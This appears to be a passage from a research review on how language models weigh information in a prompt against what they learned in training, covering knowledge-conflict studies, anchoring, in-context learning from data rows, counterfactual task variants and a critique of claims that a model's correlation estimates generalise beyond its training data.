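Several controls could narrow this down. One is to give the model the averages without the group's description, and the description without the averages. Another is to add an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week the clinic enrolled its patients. The most informative control would be to invent a patient group with a stated mechanism, such as a drug that protects the lungs only in heavy smokers, because the model's training data can't include a study of those patients.

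## When a model follows the context and when it keeps to what it learned

The estimates for patient groups changed with the description of the group, and GPT-4o's estimates changed between the real world and the invented ones. In both experiments, the prompt contained a single description and no reminder of what the model would otherwise have answered. Models keep to what they learned much more often under other conditions. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions, because it is easy to tell whether a name in the answer comes from the prompt or from training.

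### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by changing names. One of their passages stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. A model that uses the passage should answer Taiwan, and one that relies on its training should answer Germany. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated

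$$M = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers that give the original name and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute. If a model gives the original name 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time, $M$ is 0.2 divided by 0.7, or 0.29. The ratio ignores the third kind of answer, which was common.

Models went back to the original name up to 20% of the time when trained on one set of questions, and up to 75% when trained on a set of news questions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a figure of about 47% for the whole study. In one family of models, ranging from 60 million to 11 billion weights, the larger ones relied more on memory.

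These models had received extra training on question answering, and they gave the original names most often for questions that were in that training or similar to it. Their tendency to answer with the original names therefore came partly from remembering that training. Extra training on passages with swapped names reduced this tendency to a negligible level.

The swaps also produced some strange passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, point out that "Heartbreak Hotel" became the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. They found that models rarely gave memorised answers when they had several passages to read.

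Xie and colleagues (2024) instead used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer. According to Jeripity Venkata, models followed a single such passage about 96% of the time. He attributes the gap between 47% and 96% to coherence, because when only the name changes, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer and a model can detect the mismatch. This is plausible, but the two studies also used very different models, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of passage on the same model.

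### A lone document and the model's own earlier answer

Jeripity Venkata's own experiment used 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. He sorted them into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often the fact would have appeared in a model's training data. For each question, he wrote one confident sentence giving a wrong answer of the right type. He tested five models in two main conditions. In the first, the sentence came directly before the question. In the second, the model had already answered the question in its own words, and the user replied that a new source disagreed, gave the sentence and asked again.

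The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
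| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models followed it almost every time, even for famous subjects. When the models had first given their own answer, fame made a clear difference for all of them except Gemini. This fits what Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues hypothesized in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, that models rely more on prior knowledge for people and places that appeared more often in their training data.

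To measure the effect of fame, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression to the answers in the second condition:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta \ln(v+1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of following the sentence and $v$ the number of monthly page views. For Claude, $\beta$ was −0.391. Ten times as many page views therefore multiply the odds of following by $e^{-0.391 \times 2.303}$, or 0.41. If Claude follows the sentence 95% of the time for an obscure film, the odds are 19 to 1. For a film with ten times the views they are 7.7 to 1, or 89%, and for one with a hundred times the views they are 3.1 to 1, or 76%.

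How often editors had changed the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, made no difference. Jeripity Venkata used edit frequency as a sign of whether a fact is stable, but most facts about films and books never change, so the result may not hold for facts that do.

It is less clear why an earlier answer makes models more resistant. Jeripity Venkata also tried putting the earlier answer into a single message, with the words "You said". GPT-5.5 then followed the sentence 98.2% of the time overall, compared with 84.0% in the two-step conversation. He concludes that a model must have given the answer in a previous turn for its training knowledge to compete with the document. However, only the two-step version included the remark that a new source disagreed, which may itself have led the models to weigh one source against the other. Repeating the single-message version with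 that remark would separate the two explanations.

The models also had less relevant knowledge than the design suggests. Without a document, they answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so their own answers were often wrong. In the single-message version, Llama followed the sentence 83% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 57% of the time when it had been right.

Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. With the first instruction, they followed the document essentially every time. With the second, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed it 6 to 12% of the time, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. Gemini had rarely departed from the document before. Since it could do so when instructed, its earlier answers reflected a tendency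 to follow documents rather than an inability to use what it had learned.

### An easy place to test for context

In the contextual contradiction test, Gong and Castro Fernandez gave GPT-4o one context, told it to use that context, and didn't show it its own earlier estimate. Evidence from factual questions suggests that all three choices make a model more likely to follow the context. GPT-4o scored 95.2%, about what current models score when they read a single sentence about a film director. The comparison is loose, because repeating a director's name is easier than turning a short story into a correlation. But a high score in these conditions is weak evidence of how strong the pretraining association is, or of when the model would follow it instead of the context.

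A model can also accept a story set in an invented world without contradicting what it has learned. A story about cars with explosive engines, for example, makes no claim about real cars. In contrast, one of Jeripity Venkata's sentences named John Farrow as the director of the television series *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, decades after Farrow died, so a model is right to reject it.

Two changes would make the test harder. One is to ask for the real correlation first and then introduce the invented world in the same conversation. A model that keeps the two worlds separate should give two different answers, while one that tends to stick to its earlier answer might repeat it. The other is to present the surprising relationship as a fact about real data, for example in the documentation of a real table of cars. The model would then have to decide whether the cars are unusual or the documentation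 is wrong.

The easy version resembles how an analyst would use the method, because both use one description per table and include no earlier estimate in the prompt. However, real descriptions rarely contradict what the model has learned.

### Questions that need context and memory together

If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? To answer, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris, so it needs both the prompt and its memory. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) use this example in *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* to introduce another version of their GPT-4o study that included the question about rain, deserts and cacti.

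The researchers compared four kinds of premise, each followed by a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. They also tried asking the model to reason step by step and training it further on 160 examples with worked explanations. The accuracies are approximate.

| What the premise does | Example premise | Example question | Step-by-step reasoning | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with prior knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | above 95% | nearly 100% |
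| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 80% | 85% |
| Contradicts prior knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | 50% | 75% |
| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain cause flooding? | 75% | 90% |

The premise about Timmy is closest to judging correlations in an unfamiliar table. It supplies one link, and the model has to recall the other, that vegetables are healthy. GPT-4o did this fairly well, but it had trouble when the new link replaced one it had already learned.

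Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often fall back on parametric knowledge alone, but the 50% score doesn't quite support this. If the premise reverses the right answer to each question, a model that relied only on memory would score 0%, as it would in the contradiction test. A score of 50% suggests that the model sometimes used the premise and sometimes didn't, and Yamin and colleagues do describe its answers as oscillating between the two.

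The last row shows that irrelevant premises considerably lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, which was only about 65% without step-by-step reasoning. The other version of the study, however, reports good results with such premises. Jeripity Venkata cites a related finding by Cheng and colleagues (2024) that models disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained another passage, relevant or not. A changed answer can therefore be a reaction to the presence of extra text, which is another reason to include irrelevant contexts in a correlation test.

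To see why extra training helped so little, Yamin and colleagues built a small artificial version of the problem. They trained a network on made-up facts of the form "A is related to B" until it could combine two of them with over 99% accuracy. Then they trained it further on questions with a false premise, which changed the first fact in the chain, the second, or neither. The network quickly learned to use the premise when it mattered but did poorly when the premise was irrelevant, apparently because it had learned to override its stored facts every time.

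A network trained only on questions with irrelevant premises answered them almost perfectly, so the unfamiliar format wasn't the cause. When the researchers instead mixed false premises into the original training, the network learned to handle both kinds but learned ordinary facts more slowly.

The same shortcut could explain a high score on the contradiction test.

### Suggested values for known and invented quantities

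When a model names a film's director, its answer follows either the prompt or memory, but a numerical estimate can fall between the two. Psychologists have long known that a number mentioned before a question, called an anchor, pulls people's estimates towards it, even if the number is arbitrary. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether this happens with gpt-oss-120B, the OpenAI model that also compared the three patients.

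Bose tested the model on well-known real quantities and on invented ones, such as figures for commodities that don't exist. An index measured the anchor's effect, from 0 if it had none to 1 if the model essentially repeated the anchor. For people, the index is about 0.49. The model's median index was exactly 0 for the known quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented ones. Naming the experiment in the prompt or giving the model a personality made little difference. In 3 to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, the model rejected a very small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

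It would be easy to read the second result as extreme suggestibility. Bose offers another reading, which is that the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it was reasonable. A short Bayesian calculation supports this. Suppose memory suggests a value $m$, with uncertainty $\sigma_m$, and the prompt suggests a value $c$, with uncertainty $\sigma_c$. If both uncertainties are bell curves, the best estimate is

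$$\hat{r} = (1-w)\,m + w\,c, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_c^2}.$$

The weight $w$ corresponds to the anchoring index. Both $\sigma_m$ and $w$ are close to zero if the model has learned a quantity precisely, but if it has learned nothing about the quantity, $\sigma_m$ is very large and $w$ is close to 1. An ideal reasoner that treated the anchor as a serious suggestion would behave as gpt-oss-120B did in both cases.

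Bose didn't test the interesting cases, which lie in between. Correlations would be ideal for testing them, because models can usually estimate correlations roughly. A researcher could tell the model that a colleague had guessed a correlation of 0.1, then ask about pairs of variables it usually estimates well, pairs it estimates badly, and pairs with meaningless names. If the model weighs the suggestion against what it has learned, the index should rise from the first group to the last. The contradiction test can't measure this weight, because its context describes a different world. The correlation the model learned isn't evidence about the one in that world, so the best weight to give it may be zero.

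The zero anchoring effect for known quantities also seems to conflict with the film results, where one sentence led models to contradict well-known facts. This may be because the film sentence stated an answer, while an anchor is only a number that appears first. The two experiments also used different models, and Bose tested anchoring on only one.

### Rows of data as context

A prompt can also show a relationship through examples instead of stating it, and the formula for $w$ still applies. Suppose a model has learned to expect a correlation of 0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.3, and the rows in the prompt have a correlation of −0.2. With $n = 10$ rows, the sampling uncertainty of roughly $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ is 0.33, so $w$ is 0.45 and the best estimate is 0.30. With 100 rows, the sampling uncertainty falls to 0.10, so $w$ is 0.90 and the best estimate is −0.11. A model that still gives a positive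 answer after seeing 10 rows with a negative correlation may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly.

In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025) found a shift of this kind in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The models predicted insurance costs, used car prices and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes, using 10, 30 or 100 example rows with up to three variables. The researchers gave the variables their real names, replaced the names with neutral labels, or kept the names but replaced the outcomes with random numbers.

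The models' predictions were worst when the examples had random outcomes, and adding more of these examples made them worse. This suggests the models were learning from the outcomes, because a model that used the examples only as a reminder of the subject would have ignored the random numbers. Real variable names helped most with 10 examples, and their advantage over neutral labels almost disappeared with 100. Nafar and colleagues therefore place the models' behaviour on a spectrum between retrieving knowledge and learning from the prompt. More examples move it towards learning, while more named variables mainly help retrieval.

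They measured the benefit of names for each prediction as

$$\text{KER} = \frac{|\hat y_{\text{neutral}} - y| - |\hat y_{\text{named}} - y|}{|\hat y_{\text{neutral}} - y|}\times 100,$$

where $y$ is the true value and the other two terms are the predictions with neutral and real names. If a car sold for $20,000 and the model predicts $26,000 with neutral labels and $23,000 with real names, the names have removed half of the error and the score is 50. For the admissions data, the median score was near zero. The researchers suggest that models had seen less about this subject in training. The three variables were also highly correlated with one another, which left less for the names to add.

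When they gave the variables unrelated names, such as "Married" instead of "Smoker Status", the results were the same as with neutral labels. The examples seem to have quickly outweighed whatever the false names suggested. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, by contrast, meaningful names slowed learning after two variables had swapped roles. One reason may be that being married suggests little about insurance costs, so that name conflicted less with the examples.

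The language models may still have drawn on memory when neutral labels replaced the variables' names. With these labels, extra variables improved the models' predictions more than those of conventional methods, and the improvement didn't match how informative the variables were. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models recognised the numbers from training. They didn't find this pattern of improvement in the admissions data, which is consistent with their suspicion but doesn't prove it.

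### A counterfactual with a known answer

In all these experiments, memory and context compete. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, removed memory from the problem to see whether a network can reason about a hypothetical change at all. They generated pairs of numbers from the equation

$$y = \beta x + u,$$

with a new slope $\beta$ for each series. The term $u$ stands for everything else that affects $y$. After seeing a series of pairs, the network had to work out what one particular $y$ would have been if its $x$ had been different. The correct answer has three steps. First find $u$ for that pair, then change $x$, then calculate $y$ with the same $u$:

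$$y_{\text{new}} = \beta x_{\text{new}} + (y - \beta x).$$

For the five apartments from the start of this reference, the slope was 8 euros per square metre, and the apartment of 40 square metres cost 500 euros. If size affects rent in this way, size accounts for 8 × 40 = 320 euros of that rent, and everything else accounts for the other 180 euros. With 50 square metres, the same apartment would have cost 8 × 50 + 180 = 580 euros.

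Other methods give different answers. Repeating the actual rent gives 500 euros. Looking up the apartment that really has 50 square metres gives 450. Reading the rent for 50 square metres off the best-fitting line gives 530, because the line leaves out what makes this apartment expensive. An exact reference value can therefore show which method a model used, but the sign of a correlation cannot.

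A GPT-2-type network trained for this task came close to the best possible accuracy once it was given enough pairs. Three older designs that read a series one item at a time also learned the task but needed more examples. A version without attention, the mechanism that lets a network look back at earlier items, didn't learn it. Deeper networks did better than shallow ones, and training on more varied series improved results on new series.

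Miller and colleagues call these networks language models, but the networks learned only from numbers and had no associations to overcome. The experiment shows that this kind of network can carry out the three steps when its training requires them. GPT-4o was trained for a different purpose, and the experiment does not show whether GPT-4o takes similar steps when it reads about an invented world.

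### Records that point in the wrong direction

Two variables can also be positively related in one set of records and negatively related in another, even when both sets describe the same world. Suppose a drug helps patients recover, but doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients. In the hospital's records, higher doses may then be associated with poorer recovery. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses when one accounts for a third factor.

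For example, let $Z$ be the severity of the illness, $X$ the dose and $Y$ the recovery, with

$$X = 0.9Z + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = 0.5X - 1.2Z + \text{noise}.$$

If $Z$ and $X$ both have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise terms are independent, the slope in the hospital's observational records is 0.5 − 1.2 × 0.9 = −0.58. If researchers instead assign the doses at random, the records are interventional. Severity then no longer affects the dose, and the slope is 0.5.

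Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small networks on simulated worlds of this type and asked them what $Y$ would be if someone set $X$ to a given value. The correct slope was always positive, but the observational correlation was always negative. One network had observational records in its prompts, one had interventional records, and one had both. The table shows the results for 50 test worlds.

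| Records in the prompt | Right sign | Nearly flat | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the last row are consistent with chance. Each prompt contained only a few noisy records, and Xun calculated that even a perfect method using a single set would get the sign wrong in 26% of worlds. Averaging over eight sets, as in the table, reduces this to 9%, or between four and five worlds.

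Each row comes from a separately trained network, so the difference could come from the training or from the records in the prompt. Xun therefore changed the prompts given to the network trained on both kinds of record. Doubling the number of interventional records didn't help, but after Xun removed the observational records, the network got the sign right in seven of the nine worlds tested.

In a larger comparison of 37 worlds, each prompt had four interventional records plus one, two or four observational ones. With one observational record, the network got 31 worlds right and reversed 1. With two, it got 22 right and reversed 3, and with four, it got 17 right and reversed 11. The network had learned to use the interventional records, but observational ones in the same prompt suppressed that ability. The problem persisted in a network of 0.93 billion weights, which reversed 14 of 44 worlds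 with mixed records, while one with only interventional records reversed 3 of 50.

One caveat to the 41 correct signs is that every causal effect in the training worlds was positive, so a network could score well by always answering that $X$ raises $Y$. Xun found this habit when he tested the networks on worlds from a separate benchmark. The network trained on interventional records got the sign wrong in 24 of the 27 worlds with a negative effect.

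He then trained new networks on worlds with positive and negative effects in random order. The network given interventional records learned to get the sign from them, at least in worlds like those it had trained on. The network given mixed records gave nearly flat answers, so observational records still interfered. The earlier result of 41 out of 50 couldn't have shown by itself that the first network was using its evidence, because all the right answers in that test had the same sign.

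Xun's networks had a vocabulary of 41 symbols and no knowledge of the world, so we can't apply the figures to GPT-4o. His question also differs from one about correlation. Someone estimating a drug's effect should discount the hospital's records, but someone who wants the correlation in those records should expect it to be negative.

An invented context could use this difference by describing a helpful drug that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients. The drug's effect on recovery and the correlation between dose and recovery could then have opposite signs, whereas the mechanism and the correlation in the horsepower story have the same sign. A model that relies on the stated effect would give a positive correlation between dose and recovery. A model that works out what the table would look like should at least treat a negative correlation as possible, and should give one if the story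 makes severity matter much more than the drug.

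## From passing a test to a claim of generalisation

The contradiction test measured how GPT-4o responded to 84 short stories. Gong and Castro Fernandez draw a much broader conclusion from it, about correlations absent from GPT-4o's training data. In their discussion of the test, they write that the results "suggest" that the prior generalises beyond pretraining, but in the abstract they use the stronger word "show".

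### The argument step by step

The paper doesn't set out the argument in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. A model that only recalls correlations gives the same estimate whatever the context.
2. GPT-4o gave the reversed sign in 95.2% of the invented worlds.
3. So GPT-4o doesn't only recall correlations, but reasons from the context.
4. A model that reasons from the context can also do so for relationships it never met in training.
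5. So GPT-4o's prior extends to correlations that it didn't see in training.

The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4o doesn't only recall correlations, but not the claim that it reasons, because a model can also reach the new sign by following cues or by reading it off the wording. Step 4 has a different problem, which is that a model may be able to use a story about exploding engines but get nothing useful from the description of an ordinary table, since such descriptions rarely explain why two columns are related.

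The last step also changes what "extends to" means. Normally, a method generalises if it is accurate on new cases, which researchers check against known answers. In the invented worlds, the only known answer is the sign of the relationship.

"Not seen in pretraining" is ambiguous too. It could mean that nobody had published the coefficient, which is true of most correlations in a city's records. It could also mean that the training text never discussed the two variables together, or that their relationship differs from what the training text would suggest. A new table of apartment sizes and rents is unseen only in the first sense.

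### Three conclusions of different strength

The most modest conclusion is that the variable names alone don't determine the estimate. To support it, a researcher needs two contexts with the same names but different answers, and a check that the difference doesn't come from the rest of the prompt. The contradiction test provides the two contexts but doesn't include the check.

To support the stronger conclusion that the model can derive the direction of a relationship from a described mechanism, a test needs contexts that don't state the direction. Some of these must preserve or cancel the familiar relationship while being just as strange as the others. Zou and Liu's physics problems come closer to this than the stories do because their prompts didn't state any directions, although textbooks state them.

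The strongest conclusion is that the model accurately judges real relationships it has not seen. Supporting it requires real data from after the model's training, and someone must have calculated the correlations. The familiar guess must also be wrong for many of the pairs, since otherwise a model could score well from memory. Zou and Liu's house sales from 2026 meet the first two requirements but not the third, because familiar guesses, such as that larger houses cost more, still hold.

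None of these conclusions implies the next. A model could change its estimates without deriving anything. It could also derive the right direction in a short story but miss the one relevant line in a table's documentation.

### Ordinary reasons for an unusual correlation

In the invented worlds, a correlation reverses because people or machines work differently. Real correlations differ between tables for more ordinary reasons, such as which population each table covers, how its variables were measured, and which cases it includes.

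Differences between populations are often small. Gong and Castro Fernandez give correlations between altitude and precipitation for the United States and Germany that differ by only 0.1, less than half of GPT-4o's average error. They don't test whether naming the country changes GPT-4o's estimate.

Measurement can weaken a correlation. Suppose students' true abilities in maths and reading have a correlation of $\rho$, and each exam measures ability with some random error. The reliability of an exam, $R$, is the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between students. The marks then have a correlation of

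$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_{\text{maths}}\,R_{\text{reading}}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the correlation falls to 0.35. Measurement can also change the sign. If the reading column contains each student's rank, with 1 for the best, good students have high maths marks and low reading rank numbers, so the correlation is negative.

Selecting which rows appear in a table can reverse a correlation, even if nothing changes in the world or in the table's columns. Suppose maths and reading marks correlate at 0.5 among all candidates for a scholarship, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scholarship goes to the 10% of candidates with the highest total marks, and the table lists only these winners.

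To find the correlation among the winners, let $S$ be the sum of a student's two marks and $D$ the difference between them. Because the two marks have the same spread, $S$ and $D$ are independent, and

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(S) - \text{Var}(D)}{\text{Var}(S) + \text{Var}(D)}.$$

Among all candidates, the variance of $S$ is 3 and that of $D$ is 1, so the correlation is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The winners all have high totals, which reduces the variance of $S$ to 0.508 but leaves that of $D$ at 1. The correlation among winners is therefore (0.508 − 1) / (0.508 + 1), or −0.33. It is negative because a winner with a modest maths mark must have an excellent reading mark, or the total would have been too low.

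Small changes to the selection rule give very different answers.

| Students in the table | Correlation between maths and reading |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.50 |
| A tenth of them, drawn by lottery | 0.50 |
| The tenth with the highest maths marks | 0.23 |
| The half with the highest totals | 0.04 |
| The tenth with the highest totals | −0.33 |

The documentation of such a table might include a single, ordinary-sounding sentence about who receives the scholarship, without mentioning that higher maths marks go with lower reading marks. If the scholarship depended on the maths mark instead of the total, the correct estimate would change from −0.33 to 0.23. A model that relied on the column names would give a positive estimate in every row.

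Statisticians know this effect well, and a current reasoning model would probably identify it if asked about the selection rule. It is less clear that a model would identify the rule unprompted while estimating thousands of correlations.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Testing a model by changing the rules of a familiar task is an older idea than the contradiction test. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treats a task as a function $f_w$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ under a set of conditions $w$. The default world is the set of conditions that people normally assume, such as writing numbers in base 10. A counterfactual world changes one of these conditions but requires the same kind of reasoning. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 8 + 1 = 10.

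They designed 11 tasks.

| Task | Default world | Counterfactual world |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 |
| Work out a program's output | Python, which counts list positions from 0 | "ThonPy", which counts from 1 |
| Write a program | Python | "ThonPy" |
| Find the main subject and verb | English word order | Other word orders |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises that mostly fit common sense | Premises that violate it |
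| Give the coordinates of objects | Usual compass directions | Swapped, rotated or shuffled directions |
| Draw an object with code | Upright | Rotated or upside down |
| Place fingers for a chord | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned |
| Name a note in a famous melody | Usual key | Another key |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped |
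| Complete a set in the card game SET | Usual rules | One rule inverted |

A model might fail because it misunderstood the new rules. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier comprehension check for each task. In base 9, for instance, they asked the model which number follows a given one.

The four models tested, including GPT-4, all dated from 2023 or earlier. They did better than chance on most of the counterfactual tasks but consistently worse than on the default ones. In arithmetic, some scores dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the rules can't explain most of its losses. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

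Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on "narrow, non-transferable procedures" tied to the default conditions. Two results support the claim about narrow procedures. The models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. And when the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, as one would expect if it had memorised many of the base-10 sums.

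Other results support the first half. Models that did well on a default task usually did well on its counterfactual version too, so Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum. If correlations are like number bases, GPT-4o should find it easier to reverse a relationship when the reversal resembles something in its training text. Stories in which too much power is dangerous are common, so the horsepower context may have been among the more familiar.

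A model can also succeed in a counterfactual world by relying on the default one. *Reasoning or Reciting?* warns that some changes let a model translate the problem back into its familiar form, solve it there and translate the answer. Models have done this even with number bases. In some answers printed in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a model that has to add 66 and 50 in base 7 converts them to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds these to get 83, and converts the result back to 146. The answer is correct and requires several steps of reasoning, but the method works only because the model can add in base 10.

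The contradiction test allows an even shorter detour, since a model can simply recall the familiar correlation and change its sign.

### The dispute over letter puzzles

A dispute over letter puzzles shows that a low score in a counterfactual world is just as hard to interpret. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023, three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that GPT-3 solved such puzzles at least as well as students, and concluded that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

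Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that websites discuss these puzzles, so GPT-3 could have learned them. They scrambled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt, and had letters move two places instead of one. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of puzzle. It did much better on the other two, which only required deleting or rearranging letters it had already seen. Hodel and West also tested 121 students, whose accuracy stayed high, although the original study's first author had expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too.

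Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabets more systematically, by moving between 2 and 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people were right 75% of the time across all alphabets, and three GPT models were right 35 to 49% of the time. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar.

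The original researchers disagreed with this interpretation. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argue that a scrambled alphabet also requires the model to convert letters into positions in a list. This involves counting, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it used them to find the positions, and its accuracy rose to about the human level.

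Counting may not explain that improvement, though, because the two versions of GPT-4 also had different prompts. The version without programs had to give only the answer, while the one with programs usually reasoned at length first, which might have helped even without counting. Webb and colleagues could have tested this by letting GPT-4 reason at length without running programs.

Lewis and Mitchell reply that the puzzles don't require counting. To find the letter after "t" in a scrambled alphabet, you only have to look at what comes next, whatever its position. GPT-4 could do this, since it named the next letter correctly in practically every comprehension check. This is a good reply for puzzles in which one letter moves one place, but it is less convincing for those that require several such steps in a row, because a model that can do each step alone may still lose track.

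Even if Lewis and Mitchell are right about counting, a changed task can be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In the contradiction test, a model that misread "acceleration" would make the same error as one that recalled the old correlation.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that people, like models, reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the correct conclusion. A person who struggles with a false premise isn't necessarily reciting from memory, so a similar drop in a model's accuracy doesn't prove that the model is reciting.

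### What later models score

The best recent model has nearly solved the scrambled-alphabet puzzles. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 puzzles each in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*.

| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
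| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In the earlier study by Webb and colleagues, people solved 51.5% of the puzzles with letters two places apart, and four of the five models did better. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on adjacent letters at its lowest reasoning setting and 99.2% at its highest, which suggests that reasoning time matters a lot.

Long and colleagues caution that success on these puzzles isn't evidence of general reasoning ability. The puzzles also all use the same scrambled alphabet, which Hodel and West published in 2023, so it may be in recent models' training data. Using a newly scrambled alphabet would remove this doubt with almost no effort.

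Smaller and older models still lose a lot of accuracy when the rules change. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems whose rules contradict ordinary knowledge, and a 3-billion-weight model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models received examples of altered arithmetic but still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain, though larger models did this less.

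*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports the result closest to the problem of real tables. In one version of its coding problems, the model was given every value and had to predict what a program would do after a change. In the other, one value was hidden, and the model first had to infer it from what the program had done before. OpenAI's o4-mini and the open model QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on the first version but solved less than half of the problems in the second. The story about unstable engines is like the first version because it supplies the fact that matters, while a real table is often like the second because its documentation leaves out why some cases are in it and others aren't.

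### Expecting models to generalise as people do

Nobody has shown that a language model's ability to give the right sign in invented worlds goes together with an ability to read an ordinary table carefully. The two usually go together in people, so we would probably trust a person who gave the right sign in 80 of 84 invented worlds to read such a table carefully.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn about this habit in a neighbouring field that uses language models in place of people in surveys and experiments. When a model answers some questions as people do, researchers may expect it to answer related questions as people would. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence against this expectation, including models that explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it in ways that would be easy for a person who understood it.

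They also find that researchers in this field rarely check whether a study's material was in a model's training data. In a review they cite, only one of 53 studies comparing models with people tested the models' predictions on new scenarios. Without such a check, a model's success on familiar material may exaggerate how well it will do on unfamiliar material.

Good average accuracy may not be enough either. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression based on its labels was off by about 30%. The regression's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a model's errors depend on the variables under study. A filter for surprising correlations has the same weakness. If a model overestimates correlations in health data more than in housing data, the filter will flag too many health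 results, even if the model's average error is small.

Hullman and colleagues describe a way to test models that makes the scope of the claim explicit. The researcher defines the population of cases that the claim is about, then draws the test cases from it at random. The result holds for that population, within the usual margin of error, even if the model has memorised some of the cases, because the population contains memorised cases in the same proportion as the test sample. A claim about unseen correlations needs a population that contains only new data.

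### A test of the strongest conclusion

A suitable test would use pairs of real tables that have the same column names but different correlations, and whose documentation explains why the correlations differ.

1. **Choose the data.** List a set of public data sites and a period after the model's training ended, and draw tables at random from everything the sites published in that period. Keep those with at least 1,000 rows, so that the standard error of each correlation is about 0.03 or less.
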